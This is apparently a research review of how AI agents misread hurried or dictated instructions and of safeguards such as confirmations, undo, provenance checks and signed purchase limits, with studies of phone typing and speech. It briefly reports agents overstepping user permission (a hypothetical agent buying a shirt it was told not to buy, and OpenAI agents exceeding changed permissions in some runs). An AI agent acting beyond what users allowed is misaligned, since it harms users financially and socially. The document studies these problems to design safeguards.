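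The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by four-fifths but its unauthorised messages by only about a third. A purchase has an obvious last step where the agent can stop. Agents send messages constantly, though, and the policy requires approval only for certain ones. The walker's apology is a message, so the smaller improvement is more relevant to her.

Astra gained much less from the policy, mainly because it made far fewer mistakes to begin with. OpenAI had also trained it to be careful with consequential actions, so it may sometimes have stopped to ask even without the policy. Taken at face value, the results show that the policy prevented an unintended outcome in about 11 of every 100 tasks for Sol and in fewer than one for Astra. If the prompts took one minute per task, they would save time overall with Sol when a typical mistake wasted more than nine minutes. With Astra, a typical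 mistake would have to waste more than four hours. As agents improve, it makes sense to reserve confirmations for more serious actions.

The results show how well confirmation can work under favourable conditions, and they may not hold for a user on a railway platform. OpenAI deliberately made the tasks difficult, and some of the unintended outcomes were not misreadings. OpenAI also doesn't explain how it simulated the user's replies. A simulated user who reads every prompt carefully would catch many errors that the walker would approve.

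### Acting first and undoing later

Patil and colleagues prefer "post-facto validation", in which a person looks at the outcome of an action and reverses it if necessary, to "pre-facto validation", in which the person approves the action before it happens. People find it hard to predict what a piece of code will do, for example, but can often see whether the result is what they wanted. Patil and colleagues compare this to tasting a cake instead of checking the recipe, though they accept that for an audit report it may be better to check the process.

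The cake argument is weaker for the walker. "Cancel lunch with Sam Reed?" is about as easy to judge as "Cancelled lunch with Sam Reed". Undo has a different advantage for her, which is that she has to do something only when the agent is wrong. Take the earlier figures, in which an agent that is right 90% of the time makes 20-minute mistakes, and suppose that undoing a mistake takes two minutes. If she notices only half the mistakes in time, the average cost per action is

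0.1 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 20) = 1.1 minutes.

With a one-minute confirmation that catches 90% of errors, the user loses an average of 1.2 minutes, one to the confirmation and 0.2 to the errors it misses. With undo, she loses slightly less time on average, even though it catches far fewer mistakes. The calculation leaves out the time she spends glancing at notices, but she can choose when to do that.

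Making actions reversible takes some engineering. Patil and colleagues' prototype, GoEX, pairs each action with a command that reverses it. Finding the right command can be fiddly. To reverse a Slack message, for example, the agent needs to know how many messages to delete as well as which function to call. If GoEX has no reverse command on record, a language model writes one, and GoEX records whether it worked to avoid repeating a faulty reversal. Developers who need a guarantee can supply the commands themselves and restrict the agent to actions they know it can reverse.

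For files, GoEX can keep earlier versions. For databases, it can hold a change open until the user commits it or rolls it back. Before deleting an email, an agent could save a copy. Patil and colleagues also discuss making a group of actions "atomic", so that if one fails, the system reverses the others. If the walker's apology failed to send, the lunch would go back in her calendar, so she wouldn't forget it and leave her friend waiting at the restaurant.

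Patil and colleagues describe a design but report no experiment, so they offer no evidence on how often people would notice mistakes or reverse them in time.

### Actions that nobody can take back

Undo doesn't help once the colleague has read the apology. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that email has this problem and propose damage confinement, in which the user limits in advance how much harm the agent can do. Someone might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but keep the agent away from her bank, or let it read her email but not send any.

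Limiting an agent's access can block actions the user wants as well as mistakes. Without the ability to send messages, an agent can't apologise to the wrong Sam, but it can't carry out the intended apology either. GoEX tries to grant access task by task, by looking for the name of a service in the user's request. "Send a Slack message" gives the agent access to Slack but not to the bank. But "cancel fri w sam, tell him sry" names no service, so a simple text match would not find one to grant access to. Terse instructions like this may therefore help least in setting limits on the agent, even though they most need them.

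Delayed sending is a gentler option, in which the agent writes the message, tells the user and waits before sending it so that she has time to cancel. The delay has to last until she next looks at her phone, so the few seconds typically allowed by an email program's "undo send" button are too short. On Tuesday, delaying an apology about Friday's lunch by an hour does little harm. "Tell Sam I'm running five minutes late" has to be acted on immediately, though a mistake there would usually matter less.

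A phone call leaves fewer options, because the other person hears each sentence as the agent speaks it. Google's Call for Me lets the user follow a live transcript and take over, but this helps only if she is watching. A second call may cancel a mistaken reservation, but it can't recover a table the restaurant has given to someone else. For calls, and for urgent messages with serious consequences, supporters of undo have to rely on confirmation beforehand or on narrow limits, such as letting the agent ask about free tables without booking one. Their case is strongest for the many actions that people can reverse, and relying on undo for those also saves the user's attention for the rest.

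### Tracing the action to the user's words

Risk levels treat every purchase or message alike, whether or not the agent has understood the user. Provenance analysis, proposed by She and colleagues, looks for the evidence behind each action and stops any that lack it. Their program, ProvenanceGuard, ignores harmless steps such as searches, but uses a language model to make three checks before an action that would change something.

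It first checks that the chosen tool suits the part of the task the agent is working on. Then it looks for the source of each value that should come from the request or earlier results. The value needn't appear word for word. For example, a payment of $1,700 is acceptable if the user owes two months' rent at $850 a month. Finally, it checks whether the evidence would support a different action equally well. The model isn't shown the agent's choice during this last check, because it might just justify that choice.

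If the walker's agent proposed to delete the lunch, it would probably pass the first two checks, since the event is in her calendar and involves a Sam. It would probably fail the last one, because the review and the concert fit her words too. ProvenanceGuard would then block the deletion, even if the agent had good reasons to think she meant the lunch. The agent could ask her about it, so in practice the method tends to make the agent ask first.

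She and colleagues compared ProvenanceGuard with simply asking a language model whether an action matched the user's intent. They used 11 models as checkers. On 148 recorded tasks in which an agent had gone wrong, mostly because the request was incomplete, the simple check missed 44.3% and ProvenanceGuard missed 2.1%. On 62 faulty office tasks with a wider mix of errors, the simple check missed 32.4% and ProvenanceGuard missed 18.7%. ProvenanceGuard also interrupted 13% of the office tasks that the agent had completed successfully, compared with 31.2% for the simple check. If each interruption takes a minute, ProvenanceGuard adds an average of about eight seconds to each successful task.

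The evidence on needless interruptions is less clear for the incomplete requests. ProvenanceGuard interrupted 14.5% of the 34 tasks that the agent had handled properly, and the simple check interrupted 10.9%, but the sample is too small to show whether the difference is real. The extra checks cost about a cent per task and took around three seconds with a fast model, a delay that a user who has put her phone away is unlikely to notice.

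ProvenanceGuard doesn't check text that the agent composes, so it could approve a badly judged apology if the recipient is right. It also traces actions to the message the agent received, which may differ from what the user said. If speech recognition drops the "don't" from "don't cancel Friday's lunch", the received message supports cancelling it. A preview could still expose the error, because the user knows what she said.

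OpenAI uses a related safeguard for its always-on dots, in which a second model reviews certain actions and can block them. To test this reviewer, OpenAI altered records of its employees' dots so that an action was no longer permitted, for instance by removing the user's words allowing it, which hurried users also leave out. The reviewer did slightly worse on cases of ambiguous authorisation than on the other kinds.

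### Records of what the user allowed

Previews and provenance checks happen inside the agent's own system, but a purchase also involves a shop and a payment company. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, describes a hypothetical case in which a person tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 "but do not buy it", and the agent buys one anyway. The example isn't evidence of how often agents ignore such instructions, but it shows how hard the resulting dispute could be to settle.

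When an agent buys something that a customer told it only to look at, the agent's provider has a record of the instruction, the shop has the order, and the payment company has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task. The customer may have given the agent general access to her shop account weeks earlier, and that access still lets it buy things because the shop doesn't know that today's task was only to look.

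OpenAI found a milder form of this problem when it gave dots a series of related tasks whose permissions changed, often without the user saying so. The dots overstepped their permission in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. OpenAI rated these violations, such as carrying information from one task into another, as moderate and found no severe ones.

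Luitel proposes that the provider turn each request into explicit limits, such as "search for 15 minutes, no purchase", and have the user approve them before the agent starts. The provider would sign the limits digitally, and the shop would check them before accepting an order. Google's Agent Payments Protocol already creates records of the limits a user has approved, though it doesn't settle who bears the loss when something goes wrong. The AI AGENT Act, a bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in July 2026, would generally require agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users, but it wouldn't expressly require records that connect the companies involved.

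Better records would help the shirt buyer because the provider received the words "do not buy it". If she had dictated them and the speech recogniser had dropped "do not", even perfect records would show an instruction to buy and count against her. She could prove what she had said only if someone had kept the audio. Approving the limits beforehand might have let her catch the error, since the screen would have shown "purchase allowed", but only if she had read it.

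## What phones and divided attention do to people's messages

A woman messaging her AI agent while walking typed "cancel fri w sam, tell him sry" instead of "Cancel Friday's lunch with Sam Reed, apologise and suggest a day next week". It's easy to read "fri" as "Friday", but her message also left out that the plan was lunch, which no reader could work out from the text.

Hardly anyone has directly measured whether phones, hurry and distraction remove information that a listener needs or only words the listener can do without. Researchers have mostly counted words, keystrokes, errors and glances, which they can do without knowing what the sender meant. These counts still help if one also asks which words people drop.

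### The price of a word

Palin, Feit and colleagues (2019), in *How do People Type on Mobile Devices?*, had 37,370 volunteers from a typing-test website each copy 15 English sentences on a phone or other mobile device. Counting every five characters as a word, the volunteers averaged 36.2 words a minute, about 15 fewer than people who took a similar test on physical keyboards. Volunteers who typed with one finger averaged 29.2, which may be closer to the speed of someone carrying a bag.

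At the average speed, the walker's message takes about ten seconds to type and the full version about 25. Saving fifteen seconds is a fair reason to abbreviate when a train is about to leave, but it doesn't explain the missing "lunch". That word takes two seconds to type and would have cut the eight possible readings to two, because only one of Friday's events is a lunch. She probably left it out because it didn't occur to her that anyone would need it.

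Phone typists also leave more mistakes in their text. The error rate in their finished sentences was 2.34%, twice the 1.17% on physical keyboards, yet they pressed backspace less often. Palin and colleagues suggest that correcting a mistake on a phone is too much trouble. At an error rate of 2.34%, three messages as long as the walker's would contain about two wrong characters. A human reader will usually read "lumch" as "lunch", but a single wrong letter can turn one name into another.

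The walker may well make more mistakes than the volunteers did. Palin and colleagues asked for speed and accuracy, and they excluded anyone who paused for more than five seconds mid-sentence, as people do when they look up to find a platform. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing* that people make more typos when they feel free to leave them uncorrected. They built a computer model of a typist that divides its attention between hitting the keys and checking the text. Some of its errors remain because it doesn't check, and others because it checks but misses them. People who type with one finger spend about 70% of the time looking at the keys, which leaves them little time to check.

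Dictation is much faster than typing on a phone. In *Comparing Speech and Keyboard Text Entry for Short Messages in Two Languages* (2017), Ruan, Wobbrock and colleagues had 48 students copy short phrases on an iPhone, 24 in English and 24 in Mandarin. The English speakers entered 153 words a minute by voice and 52 with the keyboard. They left slightly more errors by voice (0.55% versus 0.35%). At 153 words a minute, the walker could dictate the full version of her message in about six seconds, less time than she needs to type the short one.

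Neither experiment shows what people leave out, because the researchers supplied the sentences. People who copy a sentence also don't have to decide what to say, which may be harder when speaking. Ruan and colleagues mention the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's argument that speaking uses the same mental resources as solving problems. The students they tested also sat in a quiet room with nothing else to do.

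### What people add when they speak

If people left out details mainly to save typing, they should include them when they speak. Search engines are one place to check this, because people both type and speak to them.

In two studies of Yahoo searches, spoken searches were about one word longer than those typed on phones. *Mobile Search Pattern Evolution* (Yi and Maghoul, 2011) examined searches from early 2010 and found that spoken searches averaged 3.41 words, compared with 2.23 for searches typed on phones and 2.78 for those from computers. *Searching by Talking* (Guy, 2016) compared 500,000 spoken searches with 500,000 typed ones, all made in Yahoo's phone app during six months of 2015. The spoken searches averaged 4.2 words and the typed ones 3.2.

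That extra word is seldom a noun. Nouns made up 64.3% of the words in Guy's typed searches and 52.4% in the spoken ones. Multiplied by the average lengths, this gives about 2.1 nouns per typed search and 2.2 per spoken one. Most of the difference consists of verbs, prepositions, articles and pronouns. Yi and Maghoul likewise found "in" and "at" about twice as often in speech, and they contrast "starbucks in chicago" with "starbucks chicago". In one of Guy's examples, somebody said "i need the phone number for walmart in canton connecticut please" and somebody else typed "walmart canton connecticut phone". A search engine can manage perfectly well with the second. (Guy chose such pairs because they differed so much, and other spoken searches were as terse as typed ones.)

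An agent may need some of the little words that people leave out. "Starbucks chicago" has one sensible reading, but "sam lunch fri mon" could mean moving a lunch from Friday to Monday or the reverse, and only the missing "from" and "to" would show which. A missing verb is worse, because the agent has to guess which function to call.

Even in searches, the extra words sometimes show what the person wants to know. Of the spoken searches, 9.9% began with a question word such as "how" or "what", compared with 3.7% of the typed ones. A search for only "lebron james" doesn't show whether the person wants his age, his statistics or the latest news. Searches for his name alone were 43% less common in speech than in typing, but searches that mentioned him at all were only 15% less common, so speakers who named him were more likely than typists to add something.

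Not all studies find that people say more than they type. Guy cites an earlier Google study in which spoken searches averaged 2.5 words and typed ones 2.9. A small experiment, *Voice Search and Typed Search Performance Comparison on Baidu Search System* (2019), found no significant difference in length. Longer searches may not work better. In preliminary tests, *Mind Your Language* (2013) found that people's spontaneous spoken wording hurt search results at least as much as transcription errors did. That finding may not apply to agents built on today's language models, which handle full sentences far better than the search engines of 2013.

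There is surprisingly little evidence that a slow keyboard makes people drop search terms. Kamvar and Baluja studied Google searches from 2005, when many phones had only a 12-key pad and one letter could take several presses. Searches from those phones averaged 2.3 words, compared with about 2.5 for desktop computers in *Mobile Information Retrieval* (2019), a review of such studies. In Japan in 2006, phone searches contained slightly more words than desktop searches but fewer characters, which suggests that people were saving keystrokes more than leaving out content. The researchers who studied the Japanese searches guessed that people would rather type a fuller search than have to search again.

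Yi and Maghoul found a larger gap between phones and computers, about half a word per search. But popular short searches, repeated many times, pull the phone average down. When they counted each different search only once, the phone average rose from 2.23 words to 3.6.

A vague search also does little harm, because the search engine returns a page of results and the user picks one. If people give an agent equally vague instructions, the agent will choose for them.

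### Shorter emails, and different errands

Emails show a much larger difference between devices. *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (Kooti, Aiello and colleagues, 2015) analysed replies between 1.3 million pairs of Yahoo Mail users. The median reply was 20 words on a phone, 27 on a tablet and 60 on a desktop computer. The researchers recognised phones by signatures such as "Sent from my iPhone", so they must have counted some phone replies as desktop ones, and the real gap is probably wider.

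Kooti and colleagues couldn't tell whether the shorter replies were less specific, because to protect privacy they had software count the words and nobody read the emails. A reply can be short and still leave nothing out, since the message it answers supplies the rest. If a friend asks "Lunch on Tuesday at one, usual place?", the answer "yes" settles the day, the time and the restaurant. The walker's instruction starts a new conversation, so there is no earlier message to supply what it leaves out. Seven words might be enough if she were answering an agent that had just asked whether to cancel Friday's lunch.

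People may also save the emails that need long answers until they reach a computer. If so, the phone would affect which messages people write on it more than how they write them. Reply times fit this explanation, since the median was 28 minutes on phones and 62 minutes on desktops.

The closest measure of hurry in these data is how much email people received. On days when they received more, they answered a smaller share of it and wrote shorter replies. Younger users shortened their replies more, while older users tended to leave more messages unanswered. This suggests that busy people use fewer words, but the data don't show whether their correspondents had to ask what they meant.

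People use chatbots for different things on phones and computers. Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *It's About Time*, studied 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January to September 2025, excluding workplace and school accounts. On phones, health was the leading topic at every hour of the day. On computers, work and careers led between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. If phone messages to chatbots are shorter, that might be because a question about a headache needs less explanation than one about a spreadsheet.

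The Copilot study ranks the topics and purposes of conversations but doesn't report how long people's messages were or how often Copilot misread them. In Microsoft's announcement of the study, Costa-Gomes and Spielman (2025) say their system extracts only a summary of each conversation. A summary wouldn't show that someone had left out a word such as "lunch".

People also seem more likely to treat a chatbot as a companion when they speak to it. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of people's ChatGPT logs, found that users treated ChatGPT as a companion in 35.2% of turns in audio conversations, compared with 14.2% of turns overall. Someone who treats an agent as a companion may expect it to know what a companion would know. The study didn't test that, and its categories describe the relationship, not how clear the messages were.

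### Writing between glances

People who use a phone while walking have to keep looking up from it. In *Interaction in 4-Second Bursts*, Oulasvirta, Tamminen and colleagues (2005) sent 28 people through Helsinki with a phone and a list of things to find on the web. The route covered nine situations, including a busy street, an escalator, a metro platform and a café, and small cameras recorded where people looked. Participants attended to the phone for more than 16 seconds at a stretch in a quiet laboratory, but for only a few seconds in the most demanding situations.

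Someone typing at Palin's average speed would get as far as "cancel fri w" in four seconds. The walker might therefore write her message in three bursts, watching for other passengers in between, and have to remember her place in the sentence each time.

The comparison is loose because participants in the Helsinki study didn't type anything. Oulasvirta and colleagues measured attention while web pages were loading, partly because people are freer to look away then. People probably keep their eyes on the screen for longer when typing. Participants also adapted to the more demanding situations, for instance by resisting the urge to switch tasks before they had finished. Some people may likewise stop walking to finish a message, which would protect the message but delay them by a few seconds.

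Walking also slows dictation. Ruan and colleagues cite a test of Parakeet, an older speech system, in which people entered 18 words a minute sitting down and 13 while walking. Modern software is far faster, so the size of that drop may be out of date. Like the typing tests, these figures measure only speed, so they don't show whether people said less when they walked.

Distraction might make messages longer by pushing people from typing to speech. Yi and Maghoul suspected that people speak their searches when they are too distracted to type, for example when they are lost while driving. Guy cites a survey in which 78% of teenagers who used voice search said it was useful for multitasking. People who spoke their searches also clicked on results less often than those who typed, and Guy guesses that their situation left them less able to use the phone. A distracted user may therefore send an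 agent a long spoken message that still leaves out a detail the agent needs.

### Losing sight of the listener

Suppose a speaker can see a large triangle and a small one, and has to describe the large one to a listener. If the listener can see both, "the big triangle" is a good description. If a screen hides the small one from the listener, "big" doesn't help, and the listener may wonder what the triangle is bigger than.

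Keysar and Horton (1996), in *When do speakers take into account common ground?*, used a task like this to test whether speakers allow for what the listener can see. According to *Common Ground*, a set of online notes on language use from the University of Edinburgh, speakers with unlimited time mentioned size only when both people could see both triangles. Under time pressure, they no longer adjusted their descriptions to what the listener could see.

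Keysar and Horton concluded that speakers first plan what to say from their own point of view, then check the plan for anything that conflicts with common ground. Checking takes effort, and a person in a hurry may skip it. This would explain the walker's message. From her point of view, "fri w sam" can only mean the lunch she has been worrying about. With a quiet minute, she might have reread the message and remembered the budget review.

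However, the speakers in the experiment included a word that the listener couldn't use, so it doesn't show that hurried people leave out what a listener needs. Both mistakes can come from speakers using their own knowledge as a guide to the listener's. A speaker who sees two triangles says too much to a listener who sees one. By the same reasoning, a walker who is thinking of one event might say too little to an agent that sees three, but an experiment on hurried instructions would have to test this.

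Trying harder doesn't always help. The Edinburgh notes also describe a 2012 experiment by Wardlow Lane and Liersch, who offered speakers points or cash for keeping the hidden object secret. The reward made the speakers more likely to say "big", which gave the secret away. This result gives an agent's makers some reason to doubt that users will write more carefully when the stakes are high.

Speakers sometimes catch the problem late. Gann (2012), in *Toward a Comprehensive Theory of Audience Design*, tested how quickly people adapt to new common ground and found that they often did so through speech repairs, in which a speaker corrects what they have just said. "Cancel Friday with Sam, I mean the lunch" is one such repair. It gives the agent the detail it needs, provided the agent is still listening and hasn't already acted on the first four words.

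Psychologists disagree about how much speakers adjust to their listeners in ordinary talk. The 1996 experiment drew a comment, *Common ground and everyday language use* (1998). In a later lecture, *Common ground and perspective-taking in real-time language processing*, Tanenhaus called the evidence that people act on their own private knowledge "striking", but described some of the resulting errors as "seemingly inappropriate".

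Short messages can also be a sign that a speaker has the listener in mind. In a 2007 study by Horton and Spieler, summarised in University of Edinburgh notes, young adults gave shorter descriptions to partners who already knew the objects and so needed less detail. One theory holds that people don't work out what a partner knows each time, but rely on memory and treat information as shared if they strongly associate it with that partner. A user who has arranged dozens of lunches through the same agent may come to associate it with her social life in general. She could then assume that it knows about this week's worries too, although she hasn't mentioned them.

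### Believing one has been clear

A user who knew that her message was unclear could add a word. Experiments suggest that people often don't know.

In 2002, the psychologists Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly had speakers say ambiguous sentences while trying to convey one particular meaning. The speakers often believed their listeners had understood when they hadn't. In 2005, Justin Kruger and colleagues found that people sending email similarly overestimated how well their readers could tell sarcasm from sincerity, probably because writers hear the intended tone as they type and find it hard to imagine reading the words without it.

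Keysar and Henly's experiment is closer to the walker's case, because her problem is an ambiguous phrase rather than a tone of voice. When she writes "Sam", she has only one man in mind. Both experiments produced the effect without phones or crowded stations, so a user sitting calmly at a desk may also leave out "lunch" and feel sure that the message is clear. Hurry then does harm mainly by keeping the user from rereading the message and perhaps noticing the ambiguity.

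All of these experiments involved human listeners, so the results could change in either direction with an agent. People who think of the agent as a machine may spell out things they would never explain to a friend, but they may explain less if they text it in the same app as their friends. Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that vague, exploratory conversations, such as those that open with "Hi Copilot", became much less common during 2025. Users may have been learning to say what they wanted, or they may have finished trying the product out.

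People also get different feedback from agents than from friends. If someone texts a friend "cancel fri w sam" while walking, the friend may ask "the lunch?", and after a few such questions the sender might start including the word. If an agent guesses correctly, the sender learns that the short message is enough. She may then send the same message in a week when she has two lunches with two different Sams.

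## Typing errors compared with dictated wording

Software can often correct a message before it reaches the agent. Autocorrect turns "lumch" into "lunch", and a dictation clean-up deletes an "um" or a false start. The argument for these repairs is that they take none of the walker's attention, whereas a question or a confirmation interrupts her. But the software usually has less information about her Friday plans than the agent does, and she may never notice what it changed.

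### The case for repairing the text

Most people speak less tidily than they write. Google's *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence* describes how speakers correct themselves, repeat themselves and fill gaps with "ums". It introduces Rambler, a phone dictation feature that picks out "the important parts" and fits them into "a concise message". Google's *Here’s how to use intelligent dictation in Gemini for macOS* (2026) describes a similar feature for Macs, which also catches mid-sentence corrections. Android Authority (2026) reported in April on a third Google tool, an iPhone app that restructures speech without an internet connection.

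Clean-up that catches spoken corrections could prevent a serious mistake. If the walker dictates "cancel Friday with Sam, no, Thursday", a good clean-up sends only "cancel Thursday with Sam", so the agent doesn't cancel Friday.

Untidy transcripts also seem to make language models perform worse. In *Mind the Pause*, Kumar, Gain and Ekbal (2026) studied Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. About 30% of the sentences that two modern speech recognisers produced from real conversations contained a filler, repetition, false start or self-correction. These flaws lowered the quality of models' answers by 0.5 to 1.6 points on a five-point scale and also made translations worse. Deleting the unwanted words often leaves a broken sentence, so Kumar and colleagues trained one model to mark them and another to rewrite the whole sentence fluently. The rewriting recovered most of the lost quality.

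### How the HIVE study worked

*Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026) directly compares typing errors with dictated wording. Its test suite, HIVE (Human Input-Variation Engine), makes seventeen kinds of change to the same exam questions. Six of these kinds imitate typing errors, such as hitting a neighbouring key, swapping two letters or missing a space.

The other eleven imitate speech and what dictation software does to it. In two, a language model rewrites each written question as someone might say it, either casually, with plenty of "um" and "you know", or in the measured style of a prepared talk. Four more clean up the casual version. One compresses it into a short textbook question, two use different models to tighten the wording while keeping the facts in order, and one only deletes the fillers. The remaining five each change one feature of the written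 question, such as by adding fillers or dropping capitals and punctuation.

Hu and colleagues gave the original and altered questions to five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The six benchmarks were three sets of arithmetic word problems, a set of programming tasks and two multiple-choice tests. The researchers scored about 550,000 answers and compared each model's answer to an altered question with its answer to the original. The comparison is somewhat noisy, because 7.5% of answers switched between right and wrong even when a model received the same question twice.

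On average, the six spoken forms (the two styles of speech and the four cleaned-up versions) lowered accuracy by 9.7%, and the six keyboard errors lowered it by 3.0%. These are relative changes, so a fall from 60% to 54% counts as a 10% loss. In percentage points, the spoken forms lowered accuracy by an average of 6.2.

The table gives relative losses. The last column covers only the questions that a language model judged to have the same meaning after the change.

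| Change | Loss on all questions | Loss where the meaning survived |
|---|---|---|
| Casual speech, compressed | 24.1% | 14.9% |
| Casual speech, tightened in order | 7.0% and 8.1% | 5.5% and 6.4% |
| Casual speech, fillers deleted | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| Casual speech | 7.4% | 7.0% |
| Prepared speech | 4.1% | 3.7% |
| Written question, fillers added | 4.4% | 4.3% |
| Written question, no capitals or punctuation | 2.7% | 2.7% |
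| Random wrong letters | 5.9% | 5.3% |
| Neighbouring keys | 5.0% | 4.6% |
| Swapped letters | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Missed spaces | 0.9% | 0.8% |

Speech did worse than typing only in arithmetic and programming, where the model has to construct an answer. The gap was six or seven percentage points in those tests, and there was no gap in the multiple-choice tests. An agent does both kinds of work. Picking one of three Friday events resembles answering a multiple-choice question, but the agent has to construct the apology.

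### Why the concise version did worst

One of the original questions is "Miguel uses 2 pads of paper a week ..." The compressed version is "How many sheets does Miguel use in a month if he uses 2 pads ..."

Compression did by far the most damage of any change in the study, although many people would prefer the second version, which is a concise request for the same number. Part of the reason is that the rewriting model often changed the question, which introduced a transmission error. According to the judge, only 73% of the compressed versions kept the original meaning, compared with 89% of the casual ones. But accuracy fell by 14.9% even when the meaning was preserved.

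The new word order explains little of this. Moving the question to the front of an otherwise unchanged arithmetic problem lowered scores by about two percentage points, while compression lowered them by 23 to 26. A more likely explanation is that merging two plain statements into "2 pads of 30 sheets per week" makes the reader separate them again, which small models do badly.

Removing fillers such as "um" and "like" from casual speech did not recover the lost performance. Casual speech lowered performance by 7.4% with fillers and 7.6% without them, a difference well within the noise. Fillers do some harm, since adding them to a written question lowered performance by 4.4%, but removing them from speech still leaves long sentences in which one clause runs into the next.

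This may be why Kumar and colleagues had more success. Most of their data was written sentences with fillers, repetitions and false starts added, so a perfect repair restores the original sentence. Real speech has no written original to restore. On real transcripts, the model that marked unwanted words got the whole sentence right only 33% to 63% of the time, depending on the language, compared with about 85% on artificial transcripts.

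A run-on sentence can lead a model to attach a fact to the wrong thing. In one HIVE question, each DVD lasts for 1,000 plays, and two DVDs have had 356 and 135 plays, so together they have 1,509 left. Given the spoken version, a model took 1,000 as the limit for the pair and answered 509. Hu and colleagues examined 20 such failures by hand. The model had misapplied or dropped a fact in 11 and lost track of the final question in five, and they found no arithmetic errors. An agent could make a similar mistake with "cancel Friday with Sam and tell him sorry and maybe Tuesday", where Tuesday could be a new date or a second thing to cancel.

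### Lost tokens

Hu and colleagues attribute most of the drop in accuracy to lost tokens, the words or parts of words into which a language model divides text before processing it. "Paper" is probably a single token, but a model may have to split the typo "paoer" into pieces that rarely occur together. For each kind of change, the researchers measured the share of the original question's tokens that remained. Accuracy fell more when that share was smaller, with a correlation of 0.79 across 18 kinds of change. Compression preserved only 52% of the tokens. Replacing a few words with others that sound the same ("weak" for "week") preserved 99% and did not measurably reduce accuracy. The number of new tokens mattered much less.

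However, this measure gives every token equal weight. A dictation tool could preserve nearly all of a user's tokens and still cause serious harm by dropping "don't" from an instruction.

Reasoning before answering offset the effect of typing errors but not of compressed speech. Hu and colleagues tested one model, Qwen3-8B, on 164 arithmetic problems, with and without written reasoning before each answer. Random wrong letters lowered accuracy by 7.3 percentage points without reasoning but had no measurable effect with it. The loss from casual speech changed little, from 6.4 points to 5.5, while the loss from compression grew from 27.0 to 33.5.

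The researchers again explain the pattern by token survival, but a wrong letter also destroys a token. A simpler explanation is that "paoer" still looks like "paper", so a model that reasons for longer can work out the word. A compressed question contains no misspelling to show that something needs correcting. The results cover only one model and 164 problems, which is too little to establish either explanation.

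### How many typing errors a model can absorb

Accuracy held steady until about 12% of the words contained a typing error, then fell quickly. With an error in every word, models lost 30 to 40 percentage points on arithmetic. Errors were especially harmful when concentrated in a few words. Three errors in each of 20% of the words did about twice as much damage as one error in each of 50%.

Palin and colleagues' phone typists got 2.34% of characters wrong, which is no more than about 12% of words, so an ordinary phone message may be close to the limit. But a similar percentage leaves far fewer correct words in a very short message. The written questions in HIVE averaged 41 words, so misspelling 12% of them would mean about five wrong words and 36 correct ones. A single typo in the walker's seven-word message affects 14% of it and leaves only six words to show what she meant.

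HIVE also used the easier kind of typo, since every error produced a non-word such as "paoer". It left numbers unchanged so that the correct answers would stay the same. A typo that turns "sam" into "pam", or one o'clock into two o'clock, is more dangerous because reasoning about the spelling won't reveal it.

The 12% figure may not hold outside English. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, tested 18 open models in 12 languages, using typing errors based on each language's keyboard. With about one error for every ten words, average scores fell by 3.7% to 9.9%, depending on the model's family and size, and larger models' scores usually fell less. Scores for Google's Gemma models didn't fall in English, but fell by 10.6% in Bengali and 11.9% in Russian. Scores for Alibaba's Qwen models fell by 5.6% in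 English and 17.5% in Bengali. Good autocorrection may therefore help somebody texting an agent in Bengali much more than somebody texting in English, although Zhao and colleagues didn't test this.

When people type in Japanese, software that converts text can magnify a typing error. They often type the sound of a word in Roman letters, and the software turns it into Japanese characters. If someone types "sanak" instead of "sanka" (participation), the software produces nonsense that looks nothing like the intended word. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) tested 11 models on 384 multiple-choice questions. Swapped letters lowered average accuracy from 60.9% to 56.2%, and wrong letters lowered it to 54.2%.

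Three of those models reasoned before answering, and wrong letters still lowered their scores by six to ten percentage points. This seems to conflict with the HIVE result, but it fits the simpler explanation that a model has little to reason from once the conversion has scrambled a word.

Other Japanese errors were almost harmless. When the software picked a wrong word with the same pronunciation, such as "oxidation", which is also pronounced "sanka", accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. The model could probably infer the right word from the rest of the question and the answer options. Typing an English term with the keyboard in Japanese mode, which produces a jumble of scripts, made no difference to accuracy on average. This counts somewhat against token survival as a full explanation, since few of the term's original tokens can remain, though such terms may have mattered little to most answers.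 An instruction like "cancel fri w sam" has no answer options and few other words, so a wrong word in it is much harder to spot.

### From exam questions to instructions

None of these experiments involved an agent that took actions. The models in HIVE answered single questions, without tools, a calendar or a chance to ask for clarification. A language model wrote the "speech", so the study contains no misheard words. The typing errors follow a QWERTY layout, but the researchers didn't model phone keyboards separately or include autocorrect. The models are also far weaker than those behind the assistants people used in late 2026, and Hu and colleagues warn against treating their figures as estimates for those assistants.

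Even a somewhat stronger model may cope much better. In *VocalBench-DF* (2025), which tests how AI systems handle hesitant speech, OpenAI's GPT-4o worked from transcripts and was about as accurate when speakers revised their requests as when they spoke normally. Models that processed the speech directly did worse. The order of the HIVE results, with compression at the bottom, is therefore a better guide to today's agents than the percentages are.

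The results are partly reassuring for people who type tersely. Dropping half the articles and prepositions lowered performance by only 0.2%, and losing capitals and punctuation lowered it by 2.7%. Abbreviations such as "Fri" and "w" are probably safe too, although HIVE doesn't include them. The compression result doesn't show that terse typing is harmful in itself, because in that test a small model was shortening someone else's question, whereas the walker knows what she means when she shortens her own.

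She still left out "lunch", and HIVE can't measure the effect of that omission, because exam questions contain every fact needed to answer them. Repairing the text can't recover the word either. Her keyboard could insert "lunch" only as a guess, based on less information than an agent has if it can check her calendar. Text repair is therefore a good way to handle transmission errors that leave a visible trace, but it does almost nothing for underspecification.

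### What dictation tools should leave alone

Hu and colleagues advise makers of dictation tools to remove hesitations sparingly, leave homophones alone and avoid restructuring what the user said. Turning rambling speech into a concise message is nearly the opposite. Google's rewriting model is presumably much better than the small one in HIVE and should change the meaning less often, but even an occasional error can lead an agent to cancel the wrong event.

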